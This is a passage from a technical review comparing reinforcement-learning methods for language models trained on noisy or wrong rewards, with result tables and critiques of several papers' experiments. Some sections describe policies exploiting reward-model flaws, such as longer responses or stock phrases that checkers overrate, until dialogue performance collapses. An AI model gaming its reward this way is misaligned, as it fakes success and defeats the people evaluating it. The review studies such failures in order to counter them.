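| | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.33 | 48.38 | 56.34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| | 0.3, 0.4 | 65.69 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.69 | 34.98 | 38.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 |
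| | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.24 | 24.87 | 31.58 |

The corrected version scored higher in all 16 comparisons with flipped rewards, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. This is too consistent to be luck, even though each result comes from a single seed. The reason the correction helps is less clear. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so a change of scale could explain little of a 5- or 10-point gain. A run with uncorrected rewards, a smaller β and a larger learning rate would be the obvious control, but the paper doesn't include one.

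Llama-3.2-1B also scored higher with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones at the three lowest noise levels. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. But corrected rewards have the same average as clean ones and more variance, so the formula gives no reason to expect higher scores, and the clean run may have been a poor one.

Clipping had a similar effect to the correction. In a shorter, 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, PPO-style clipping alone raised scores by 5.7 to 6.8 points and the correction alone raised them by 5.6 to 6.7, while using both worked best. With a much tighter clipping range, the correction added about a point at most, and at the highest noise level the score was 33.13% with the correction and 34.36% without it.

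For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues need a different divisor, because the usual one removes the correction. They estimate the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had:

Z = Var(R̂) − [ R̄ ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − R̄) ρ0(1 − ρ0) ] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)²

Here R̄ is the mean corrected reward in the group, and the bracket estimates the variance that the flips added. With ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 and a policy that is right half the time, the calculation is 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, which is the clean variance. The advantage is the centred corrected reward divided by √Z.

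With five responses, this estimate is very unstable. Suppose ρ0 = 0.3 and ρ1 = 0.4. If the checker accepts one response of five, Z is exactly 0, and the size of the update depends on an arbitrary minimum in the code. If it accepts two, Z is 0.89, more than three times the largest variance possible for a 0/1 reward. The GRPO experiments used lower error rates, where the problem is milder.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tested real reward models, converting positive scores to 1 and negative ones to 0. To measure the error rates, they held out 20% of the training set, took the correct solutions and spoiled half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs. On GSM8K this gave about 1,494 examples. They estimated that the sampling error in 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 was at most roughly 18% or 24%, depending on the reward model. That bound doesn't account for the difference between spoiled solutions and the policy's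 own mistakes, which may well get positive scores more often.

| Policy, algorithm and test | Reward model (ρ0, ρ1) | Uncorrected, % | Corrected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr.GRPO, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.22, 0.32) | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr.GRPO, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.22, 0.32) | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | 52.52 | 59.21 |
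| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.22, 0.32) | 76.47 | 79.12 |
| | AceMath-7B-RM (0.02, 0.39) | 72.37 | 75.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr.GRPO, APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B (0.53, 0.23) | 9.01 | 10.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr.GRPO, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B (0.53, 0.23) | 8.55 | 8.68 |

In one version of the GRPO experiments, which serves as an accidental control, the researchers corrected the reward but kept the usual standardisation. By their own algebra, this should give the same updates as no correction, yet accuracy changed by −3.65 points with one reward model and +0.76 with the other. The drop is more likely to reflect variation between equivalent runs, although the researchers take it as confirmation that the new divisor is necessary. Variation of three or four points would exceed the gains of 2.65 and 2.81 points reported for the full GRPO method.

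### The forward correction and appeals

Cai and colleagues propose a second method, the forward correction, that uses only the false-negative rate, ρ1. It replaces the advantage with ρ1 for an accepted response and ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one. If ρ1 is 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8, and a right answer's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false-positive rate, ρ0, is 0.1, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

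Both weights equal the observed reward minus (1 − ρ1), so the forward correction is a REINFORCE-style update with a constant baseline of 0.8. A constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so the update's direction is right on average even if the estimate of ρ1 is badly wrong, as an appendix to the paper acknowledges. This explains why accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues varied the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3.

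They say the forward correction has low variance because it avoids the division. But dividing a reward by a constant scales signal and noise equally, and the correction's fixed baseline can be a poor choice. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, the average observed reward is 0.135. The average squared weight is 0.56 with a baseline of 0.8, but only 0.12 with a baseline at the mean. If the checker rejects all eight responses, the forward correction lowers the probability of each with a weight of 0.8, while GRPO makes no update.

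Cai and colleagues estimate ρ1 during training by rechecking a sample of rejected responses. A rule-based checker grades every response, and TinyV, a language-model judge with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. If the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 responses and TinyV overturns 10 of the 62 rejections it rechecks, then about 100 of the 624 rejections in the batch are wrong, so ρ1 ≈ 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. The estimate is smoothed by averaging over earlier training steps.

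The method assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's reversals are correct. If TinyV also accepted a fifth of the truly wrong answers among the 62, it would overturn about 20, and the estimate would rise to 0.33. In a separate check on 500 MATH-500 answers, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

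Training used DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. These are average accuracies on six mathematics tests, with one attempt per problem:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
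| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. That lead disappeared for two of the four models when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 42.4% with the correction and 42.6% with the plain checker, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.8% with the correction and 27.7% with the plain checker.

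Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, although they were meant to restore rewards wrongly denied to correct answers. TinyV probably also rewarded wrong answers. The same doubtful reversals are used to estimate ρ1, but the forward correction is robust to a bad estimate.

With rewards artificially flipped at ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, both corrections improved on uncorrected GRPO and came close to training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues then made the false-negative rate depend on format, at 5% for standard answers and 45% for risky formats such as decimals, and kept the false-positive rate at 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training. With this noise, its average fell to 17.6% after training without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

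This is a mild test of errors that depend on the response, because the policy could reduce them by writing its answers in a standard format. A checker that rewarded a stock phrase would give the policy a more harmful shortcut.

The corrected and uncorrected runs also differ in more than the correction. The uncorrected runs use GRPO with its usual standardisation. The backward correction uses RLOO's baseline and a fixed or slowly changing scale, while the forward correction uses a constant baseline. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation rather than from the correction. Running RLOO on uncorrected rewards would separate the two explanations.

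Zhu and Kang's test showed that correction is not enough for wrong reference answers, even when it uses the true noise rate. If 20% of reference answers are wrong, the false-negative rate is close to 0 for most prompts and 1 for the rest, and no correction based on the average can separate the two groups.

### Reweighting the advantage

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, make noisy groups count for less. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that each reward flips with the same probability p in both directions. If the checker accepts a share r̄ of a group, the estimated share of right answers is t = (r̄ − p)/(1 − 2p), limited to the range from 0 to 1. S-GRPO multiplies GRPO's advantage by the weight

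w = (1 − 2p) √(t(1 − t)) / √(r̄(1 − r̄))

This is the correlation between the observed and the true reward. It minimises the expected squared difference between the advantage that training uses and the one that clean rewards would have given. In a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted response becomes:

| Accepted responses | GRPO | S-GRPO, p = 0.1 | S-GRPO, p = 0.15 | Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
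| 1 | 2.65 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A single false positive in a group of wrong answers therefore loses more than half its influence at p = 0.1 and all of it at p = 0.15. So does a single right answer on a hard prompt. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, and a good rule-based checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. About 83% of the accepted responses are then right, yet S-GRPO with p = 0.15 gives no weight to any group with only one accepted response. The assumption of equal error rates poorly fits checkers that reject far more right answers than they accept wrong ones.

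When positive and negative rewards are each flipped 10% of the time, S-GRPO multiplies the advantage in a balanced group by 0.8, which reduces the average error of each step. Noise-corrected Dr.GRPO instead multiplies it by 1.25, so that the step is correct on average. The learning rate can offset either change in scale, so the more important difference is that S-GRPO also changes how much each prompt influences the update relative to the others.

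Shen and colleagues apply "noise" to something other than a mistaken verdict on the answer. They mean a right answer that follows from flawed reasoning, or a wrong answer after mostly sound reasoning. Their tests still score only the final answer. They trained three models on 8,500 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
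| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 37.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.7 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |

Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a like-for-like comparison with Dr.GRPO, because the Dr.GRPO scores for the other two models come from earlier papers. Shen and colleagues averaged the three best checkpoints of their own runs, which raises those scores, and they report the spread between checkpoints rather than between separate training runs. The comparison with GRPO is fairer because they ran both methods in the same way, and S-GRPO led GRPO by 3.4, 1.5 and 4.5 points.

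They also deliberately flipped some rewards. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO, and with 20% it made no visible progress in 100 steps while S-GRPO kept improving. GRPO's failure is surprising because flipping 20% of rewards should still leave 60% of the average update. Lv and colleagues found that PPO learned with 40% of rewards flipped, and El Mansouri and colleagues found that uncorrected Dr.GRPO learned at error rates of 30% and 40%. GRPO gives lone successes large advantages, which may explain part of the difference, but 100 steps is also a short test.

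### Replacing wrong reference answers

When the stored answer is wrong, the most direct remedy is to change it. Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement, which does this during training. They also distinguish wrong labels that the policy can reproduce from those it cannot, which indicates which labels need correcting most urgently.

A wrong label that the policy never reproduces only wastes a prompt. But if the policy reproduces it in 10% of its responses, 57% of groups of eight responses contain the mistake at least once. Training rewards the mistake in each of those groups, so it appears more often.

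The policy's own majority answer is an obvious replacement label. If the policy gives the right answer in 60% of its responses, a majority vote will usually repair the label. But on a hard problem, the policy may give the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Relabelling would then replace a correct reference with that wrong answer, which starts the confirmation loop that Zhu and Kang describe. A relabelling rule should therefore replace the stored answer only when the policy has become more reliable than that answer, and agreement among responses is weak evidence of that.

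### Rewards that are shifted rather than flipped

A learned reward model gives graded scores, and its typical error is to score some kinds of responses too high or too low. Converting the scores to 0 or 1 lets the flip corrections apply but discards the differences between responses on the same side of the threshold. Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest score for each response, which is the worst case over an uncertainty set containing only those models. El Mansouri and colleagues cite *Reward-Robust RLHF* (2024) as an example of using an ensemble of reward models to represent uncertainty.

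Three reward models might score four responses to one prompt as follows, with Dr.GRPO advantages computed from the mean or the lowest score:

| Response | Scores | Advantage from the mean | Advantage from the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ordinary | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Wrong, ordinary | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| Wrong, with stock phrase | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | +0.04 | −0.18 |
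| Right, unusual method | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.11 | +0.03 |

The phrase doesn't raise one model's score, and that low score is enough to turn a small reward into a penalty. But the unusual correct solution also loses most of its credit, because one model gives it a low score too. The lowest score alone doesn't show whether the model that disagrees is right.

The protection also fails if all the models make the same mistake. If the second model had also given the phrase 0.8, the lowest score would be 0.8, and that response would have an advantage of +0.28. Adding models helps only if they make different errors, and models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same human comparisons are likely to share many errors.

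Random disagreement among the scores has little effect. The lowest of three scores with independent, normally distributed errors is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true score. If the errors are equally large for all responses to a prompt, subtracting the group baseline removes this offset, just as it removes a constant margin.

### Giving more weight to the worst prompts

Distributionally robust training leaves the rewards alone and assumes a worst case over the mix of prompts. The developer divides the prompts into groups, for example by subject or difficulty. With J₉ as the average reward on group g, the objective is

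max over π, min over q of Σ₉ q₉ J₉(π)

where q is a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. One common way to approximate the minimum is to multiply each weight by exp(−ηJ₉) after every round and rescale the weights so that they still add up to 1. The constant η controls how quickly they move.

Suppose three groups have success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, and start with equal weights and η = 1. After one round, the weights are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. If the success rates don't change, the weights after five rounds are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79. Giving the weakest group more weight helps if it contains hard problems that the model can learn. If its success rate is low because a fifth or more of its references are wrong, training concentrates on the worst data.

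S-GRPO would often do the reverse, because it reduces the weight of groups in which few responses succeed. A low success rate may mean that the policy needs more practice, as distributionally robust training assumes, or that the few rewards are false, as S-GRPO assumes. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A larger weight also has no effect under GRPO when all responses to a prompt receive the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight responses contain no success. Sampling 32 responses reduces this to 19%, so it may help when increasing the weight doesn't. But if the policy never solves the prompt and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of responses, 81% of groups of 32 will contain at least one false reward.

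### What each method needs to know

The methods need different information in advance, and the consequences of getting it wrong also differ:

| Method | Required information | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction, noise-corrected Dr.GRPO | ρ0 and ρ1 | Wrong step size, or a reversed update if the estimates exceed 1 in total |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | ρ0, ρ1 and enough responses to estimate the clean variance | Erratic step size for individual prompts |
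| Forward correction | ρ1 | Mostly a noisier update |
| S-GRPO | One flip rate p for both directions | Too high a rate discards rare successes, too low a rate keeps false ones |
| Label refinement | When to trust the policy over the stored answer | Correct references become wrong |
| Lowest of several reward models | Reward models with different errors | Shared errors remain |
| Distributionally robust training | Prompt groups with similarly reliable rewards | Training concentrates on bad labels |

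Estimating error rates takes relatively few model calls or labelled examples. Cai and colleagues needed about 8,000 calls to TinyV in one training run, and El Mansouri and colleagues needed about 1,500 examples with known correct solutions. But an average rate can't identify a particular wrong verdict, so it offers little help against stock phrases or wrong references. Several reward models or a relabelling rule can change the verdict on one response or prompt, but they need another source of judgement that is right where the original reward is wrong.

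## Training stability: what is measured and what was observed

Researchers who call a training run stable may mean that the value model's loss changes smoothly, that the reward during training holds steady or rises, or that the policy's score on separate test prompts doesn't fall. Only the test score shows whether the policy still performs its task, and it can fall while the other two measures show no problem.

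### Why smooth curves can mislead

A low value loss is weak evidence of a good value model, because the targets may consist largely of the model's own predictions. Suppose the policy always solves a prompt, earning a reward of 1, but the value model predicts 0 at every position of a 300-token response. At λ = 0, the target at each position except the last is the prediction one token later, so 299 of the 300 positions show no error. The mean squared error is about 0.003, although every prediction is too low by 1. At λ = 1, every target is 1, and the same predictions have a mean squared error of 1.

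A good value model can also have a high loss. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, a perfect model predicts 0.5 before the first token, and its squared error there is 0.25 whether the response succeeds or fails.

In the VRPO experiments, Zhu and colleagues also tracked explained variance, which is 1 − Var(R̂ − V)/Var(R̂), where R̂ is the return that GAE computes. Explained variance rose steadily for VRPO on mathematics and science questions. But when λ is below 1, R̂ contains the value model's own predictions, so this measure has the same weakness as the loss.

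The training reward has a different problem, since it comes from the checker or reward model whose errors are in question. If a reward model overrates long answers, the training reward rises as answers get longer, regardless of their quality. Test scores avoid this only if they come from a different grader, and they still depend on when during training researchers test the model.

### Robust Bellman PPO has no dialogue score

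In the DVPO experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that Robust Bellman PPO had a stable loss and a reward curve that looked optimistic. On tasks outside the training domain, however, the policy often wrote long, incoherent answers and broke the required response format. They therefore give no dialogue score for it, although they could score its answers to mathematics and science questions.

This leaves the size of the failure unknown. The researchers could have reported the share of malformed responses, or counted each one as a failed conversation to get a number comparable with the other methods' results.

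The DFPO experiments used a second version of the baseline, which takes the lowest of 200 predicted values. Its dialogue output also broke the format, as did the output of BAPO, which adapts PPO's clipping limits, and FlowRL, which trains the policy to match a distribution of rewards. BAPO and FlowRL don't take a worst case over values, so this failure can occur without pessimism.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to supervision that is too coarse to teach individual formatting tokens. They describe Robust Bellman PPO as bounding a single return for the whole response. This is hard to reconcile with the DVPO paper, in which the baseline has several value estimates for each token. GRPO assigns credit even more coarsely, yet its dialogue output could be scored.

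In a plot in the DFPO paper, Robust Bellman PPO's token advantages reached 19.1 for one answer to an astronomy question, while ordinary PPO's stayed below 0.8. When rewards are 0 or 1 and value predictions stay in the same range, no advantage can exceed 1. Unless the plotted numbers were rescaled, the value model was predicting returns far below any the policy could receive. This is only one response, but it shows that a stable loss may not reveal large errors in the value predictions.

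### The Honor-Dialogue experiments

The dialogue results all come from Honor-Dialogue, a dataset of task-oriented conversations in which an assistant answers phone calls for a user. The user sets goals for different kinds of call. The assistant must identify which goal applies, state whether the conversation is still going on, and write a reply. In one example, a currency-trading service calls to confirm a transaction, and the assistant replies that the user is unavailable, asks for an analyst's opinion and requests another call the next day.

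The reward comes from a learned reward model, which the researchers trained on 36,000 labelled samples. The policy and the reward model both started from Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the dialogue data. After training, GPT-4o interacted with the policy and graded it by a fixed rubric. The reported score is the mean of three percentages:

- task completion, for whether the assistant achieved what the user wanted
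- ask completion, for whether it dealt with the details of the request
- goal completion, which despite its name covers fluency, coherence and appropriateness.

To check GPT-4o's grading, four of the company's professional annotators scored goal completion in 1,110 conversations. Their individual averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.69 out of 5, and their overall mean was 4.526, compared with 4.505 for GPT-4o. Two graders can have the same mean and still disagree about most conversations, so these figures don't establish the strong consistency that Zhu and colleagues infer from them. The high averages also mean that the sample contained few bad conversations, so the check provides little evidence about how GPT-4o grades a policy that has collapsed. Still, grading error is unlikely to explain a drop of 40 points or more.

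### Collapse and longer responses

In the VRPO experiments, all methods started at 85.87%. These are the average scores, in per cent, as training went on:

| Step | PPO | GRPO | PPO, modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.17 | 83.63 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 81.40 | 48.10 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 52.40 | 39.10 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 48.07 | 36.27 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| Last | 40.13 | 36.17 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

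Ordinary PPO achieved the highest score in the table, at step 50. A developer who tested the policy regularly and kept the best checkpoint would have done as well with PPO as with VRPO. VRPO's advantage is that its scores stay high for longer, so the stopping point matters less. VRPO also declined, finishing about two points below the starting model. Its task completion rose from 72.1% at the start to 75.9% at step 100, then fell to 68.9% by the end.

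For the third column, Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the reward model instead of the value model and then trained with PPO. The policy collapsed almost as quickly. They conclude that it is better to correct noisy rewards in the value model. The result is evidence against this change to the reward model, but a reward model with fewer errors might still have prevented the collapse.

Response length changed along with the scores. Average length grew sharply under PPO and GRPO but moved only from 94 to 95 under VRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a reward model that overrates long responses, and they observe that noisy training concentrated high advantages near the end of correct answers. This explanation is plausible, and a run with a length penalty or length-corrected rewards would test whether the longer responses caused the collapse.

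It is less clear why VRPO should resist a bias towards length. At λ = 1, a better baseline would still leave the average update favouring longer responses, and length should pass through the information bottleneck as easily as a stock phrase does. The protection must come from something else, perhaps λ below 1, smaller effective updates, or a KL penalty that constrained the two policies by different amounts. The training configuration listed for VRPO includes neither λ nor the penalty's weight β. PPO runs with a stronger KL penalty would be the natural comparison.

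### PPO at 500 and 1,000 steps

The DVPO experiments used the same dataset but excluded transport, healthcare, social life and finance from the policy's reinforcement learning, leaving 50,952 conversations for training. The test set had 1,004 conversations about everyday services, which counted as in-domain, and 2,077 about the four excluded subjects. The shift between them was mild for this model, which scored 86.7% on everyday services and averaged 86.1% on the excluded subjects before reinforcement learning.

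The DFPO paper reports results for the same five subjects, with identical starting scores, after twice as many steps:

| Method | DVPO paper, 500 steps, % | DFPO paper, 1,000 steps, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.26 | 86.26 |
| GRPO | 28.75 | 27.82 |
| Dr.GRPO | 56.39 | 48.42 |
| PPO | 85.20 | 61.55 |
| REINFORCE++ | 83.85 | 81.15 |
| DVPO | 86.79 | not tested |
| DFPO | not tested | 87.31 |

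(The DFPO paper's text gives 86.65% for its own method, perhaps from another checkpoint.)

PPO had lost only one point by step 500 here, whereas in the VRPO experiments it had lost more than 30 points by step 150. The 1,000-step column suggests that PPO also collapses in this setting, but much later. Zhu and colleagues write that they compared models at 500 steps because some methods deteriorate badly with longer training. This choice affects the ranking, because PPO would have looked far worse at a later checkpoint.

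The different training data may explain some of the delay. The VRPO experiments used up to 80,000 conversations, without the exclusions, and a reward model can make different errors on different subjects. Batch size may also have contributed. VRPO used 128 conversations per step, and PPO's steepest fall came after the policy had seen between 12,800 and 19,200 conversations. The DVPO configuration doesn't list a batch size, but it was probably smaller, because 500 steps of 128 would need 64,000 conversations, more than the training set held. With 32 per step, 500 steps would cover 16,000 conversations, the middle of the range where PPO fell in the VRPO experiments. But the policy would also have received four times as many updates over the same number of conversations, which should make it collapse sooner.

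Chance may explain the rest of the disagreement about PPO. Each paper gives only one dialogue result per method and checkpoint, and the point at which a policy starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model could vary a lot between runs. Repeating PPO with several seeds in one of the two settings would measure that variation. Until then, the disagreement remains unexplained. GRPO collapsed in all three papers.

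The gains of the new methods are small compared with these collapses. DVPO ended half a point above the starting model. Its average task completion was 73.66%, up from 71.48%, and PPO's was 71.82%. If each conversation counts as either completed or not, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 1.2 points, excluding variation between training runs. PPO also scored higher than DVPO on healthcare and finance. The table is good evidence that DVPO had not collapsed by step 500, but little evidence of a difference between DVPO and PPO at that point.

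The REINFORCE++ results are hard to reconcile with the view of Zhu and colleagues, in the VRPO paper, that a strong value model is essential to stability. REINFORCE++ has no value model, yet at 1,000 steps it was almost 20 points ahead of PPO. Its batch-wide normalisation or its KL penalty may have helped. But at 500 steps its task completion on healthcare calls had dropped from 77.2% to 47.9%. The average for that subject was still 77.7% because the other two measures stayed near 90% or above.

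### PPO can collapse with correct rewards

PPO can fail even when the rewards are correct. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, low initial value estimates pushed the policy towards short answers, whereas on Honor-Dialogue the policy moved towards longer ones.

A small example shows how a value error can change length in either direction. Suppose that the policy can stop now, with a 50% chance of being right, or write another sentence that leaves this chance unchanged. Neither choice is better, so both should have an average advantage of 0. Now let the value model predict 0.1 for unfinished text instead of 0.5:

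| Choice | Average advantage, λ = 0 | Average advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 |
| Continue | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 |

At λ = 0, training favours stopping, even though the checker makes no mistakes. If the value model predicted 0.9 for unfinished text, stopping would get an advantage of −0.4 and continuing would get 0, so responses would get longer. At λ = 1, the two choices always get the same advantage, so the value model's error only adds noise.

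Value pretraining is meant to remove errors in the value model before the policy starts to change. *VAPO* also sets λ = 1 in the value target, so the value model does not train on its own early errors.

In AsyPPO, training with a single small value model was unreliable, again without deliberately wrong rewards. This is further evidence that whether PPO trains at all can depend on the value model.

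Some of PPO's trouble on Honor-Dialogue may therefore have come from an ordinary value-model problem instead of noisy rewards. The dialogue tables don't include PPO with a pretrained value model. If that version also collapsed at λ = 1, the reward model would be the more likely cause. If it stayed near 86%, there would be little need for a bottleneck or a distribution of values on this task.

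## Accuracy on mathematics and science tests, in the trained domain and outside it

Robust Bellman PPO has no dialogue score, so the evidence for or against it comes from mathematics and science questions. Zhu and colleagues trained on one subject and tested on both, so these experiments also provide evidence about transfer. Robust Bellman PPO scored about the same as ordinary PPO overall, and DVPO and DFPO scored a few points higher than both. The claim that pessimism harms transfer depends mostly on one comparison, in which the difference is smaller than its likely error.

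### Training on the model's own majority answers

In the DVPO experiments, Zhu and colleagues made the training labels from the model's own outputs. Qwen3-8B answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the label. They kept a mathematics question if at least three of the five answers agreed, which left 31,209 of the 39,000 questions they took from the Light-R1 dataset. For science they required only two matching answers, which left 10,075 of the 26,529 graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA.

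When such a label is wrong, it is the model's most common wrong answer, and a value model trained on the same labels can't detect the error. A better value model can therefore help only indirectly, for instance by learning more from the correctly labelled questions.

The comparisons for DVPO and DFPO don't include a run on the datasets' original answers, which would show how many points each method loses because of the wrong labels. Without that run, a higher score may mean that a method resists noise, or just that it trains better in general.

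The four mathematics tests are MATH-500, AIME24 (30 competition problems), Minerva-Math (272 undergraduate problems) and AMC23 (40 easier competition problems). The three science tests are SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields). The overall score is the plain average of the seven percentages, so AIME24 counts as much as MATH-500.

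### Robust Bellman PPO against the other methods

These are the overall averages in the DVPO paper, in per cent. The last column is for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family:

| Method | 8B, mathematics training | 8B, science training | 1.7B, science training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.64 | 34.64 | 30.78 |
| GRPO | 35.28 | 35.77 | 31.70 |
| PPO | 34.72 | 37.34 | 32.45 |
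| REINFORCE++ | 36.65 | 37.72 | 32.75 |
| Dr.GRPO | 36.75 | 36.25 | 32.18 |
| Robust Bellman PPO | 35.98 | 36.23 | 31.72 |
| DVPO | 39.70 | 39.63 | 34.47 |

Robust Bellman PPO scored 1.26 points higher than PPO after mathematics training, but 1.11 and 0.73 points lower in the other two settings. It trailed REINFORCE++ and Dr.GRPO in all three settings, though once it was only 0.02 points behind Dr.GRPO. It led GRPO by 0.70, 0.46 and 0.02 points. It never scored below the starting model, so these results don't show the kind of collapse that occurred with some methods on dialogue.

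Robust Bellman PPO did not beat REINFORCE++ or Dr.GRPO here, although neither of those methods has a value model. It should have done so if a pessimistic value were an effective defence against wrong labels. This is only a modest argument against Robust Bellman PPO, because the labels contain the kind of error that a value model can't detect.

DVPO scored highest in all three settings, ahead of Robust Bellman PPO by 3.72, 3.40 and 2.75 points. This consistency makes it likely that DVPO is better on these tests, but the size of its lead and the reason for it are much less certain.

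### DFPO and the shared baselines

The DFPO paper uses the same training data and tests, and Zhu and colleagues add four more baselines. Two of these, BAPO and FlowRL, also appeared in the dialogue experiments. The other two are KTAE, which gives more weight to tokens it identifies as important, and λ-GRPO, which learns how to weight different tokens.

| Method | 8B, mathematics training | 8B, science training | 1.7B, science training |
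|---|---|---|---|
| KTAE | 34.62 | 36.62 | 29.41 |
| λ-GRPO | 37.51 | 36.45 | 32.33 |
| BAPO | 34.48 | 37.71 | 29.12 |
| FlowRL | 38.78 | 38.37 | 32.30 |
| DFPO | 39.34 | 40.25 | 33.75 |

DFPO beat the best baseline by 0.56 points after mathematics training, 1.88 after science training and 1.00 on the small model, where REINFORCE++ was the runner-up. But on the small model DFPO scored lower than the simpler DVPO had, so a more detailed distribution of values did not consistently improve on a list of quantiles.

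BAPO's results illustrate how much a single score can vary. The model trained with BAPO on science solved 60% of AIME24, the highest score of any method in that comparison, but the one trained on mathematics solved 38.33%, less than the starting model.

Most scores for the older baselines are the same in both papers. After science training, the scores for GRPO, PPO, REINFORCE++, Dr.GRPO and Robust Bellman PPO match on every test. All 21 Robust Bellman PPO scores across the three settings are identical to two decimal places. The DFPO results therefore don't provide a second measurement of Robust Bellman PPO, and if its run in the first paper was unlucky, the scores in both papers would reflect that.

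After mathematics training, the overall averages for all these baselines except Robust Bellman PPO are higher in the DFPO paper than in the earlier comparison. GRPO and PPO rose by only about 0.1 points, because of their science scores, but REINFORCE++ rose from 36.65% to 38.10% and Dr.GRPO from 36.75% to 38.23%. The DFPO paper does not explain the changes. If the researchers only retrained the models, overall averages can differ by about 1.5 points between runs. If they tuned the baselines better the second time, the earlier comparison was unfair to those baselines. Either way, DVPO's lead over Dr.GRPO after mathematics training falls from 2.95 points to 1.47 when the later Dr.GRPO figure is used.

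### VRPO on three models

The VRPO experiments cover a wider range of models. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pseudo-labelled mathematics questions. These are the averages over the four mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.38 | 58.40 | 25.31 |
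| GRPO | 21.63 | 59.26 | 23.88 |
| PPO | 33.92 | 58.40 | 22.79 |
| VRPO | 41.35 | 60.55 | 24.85 |

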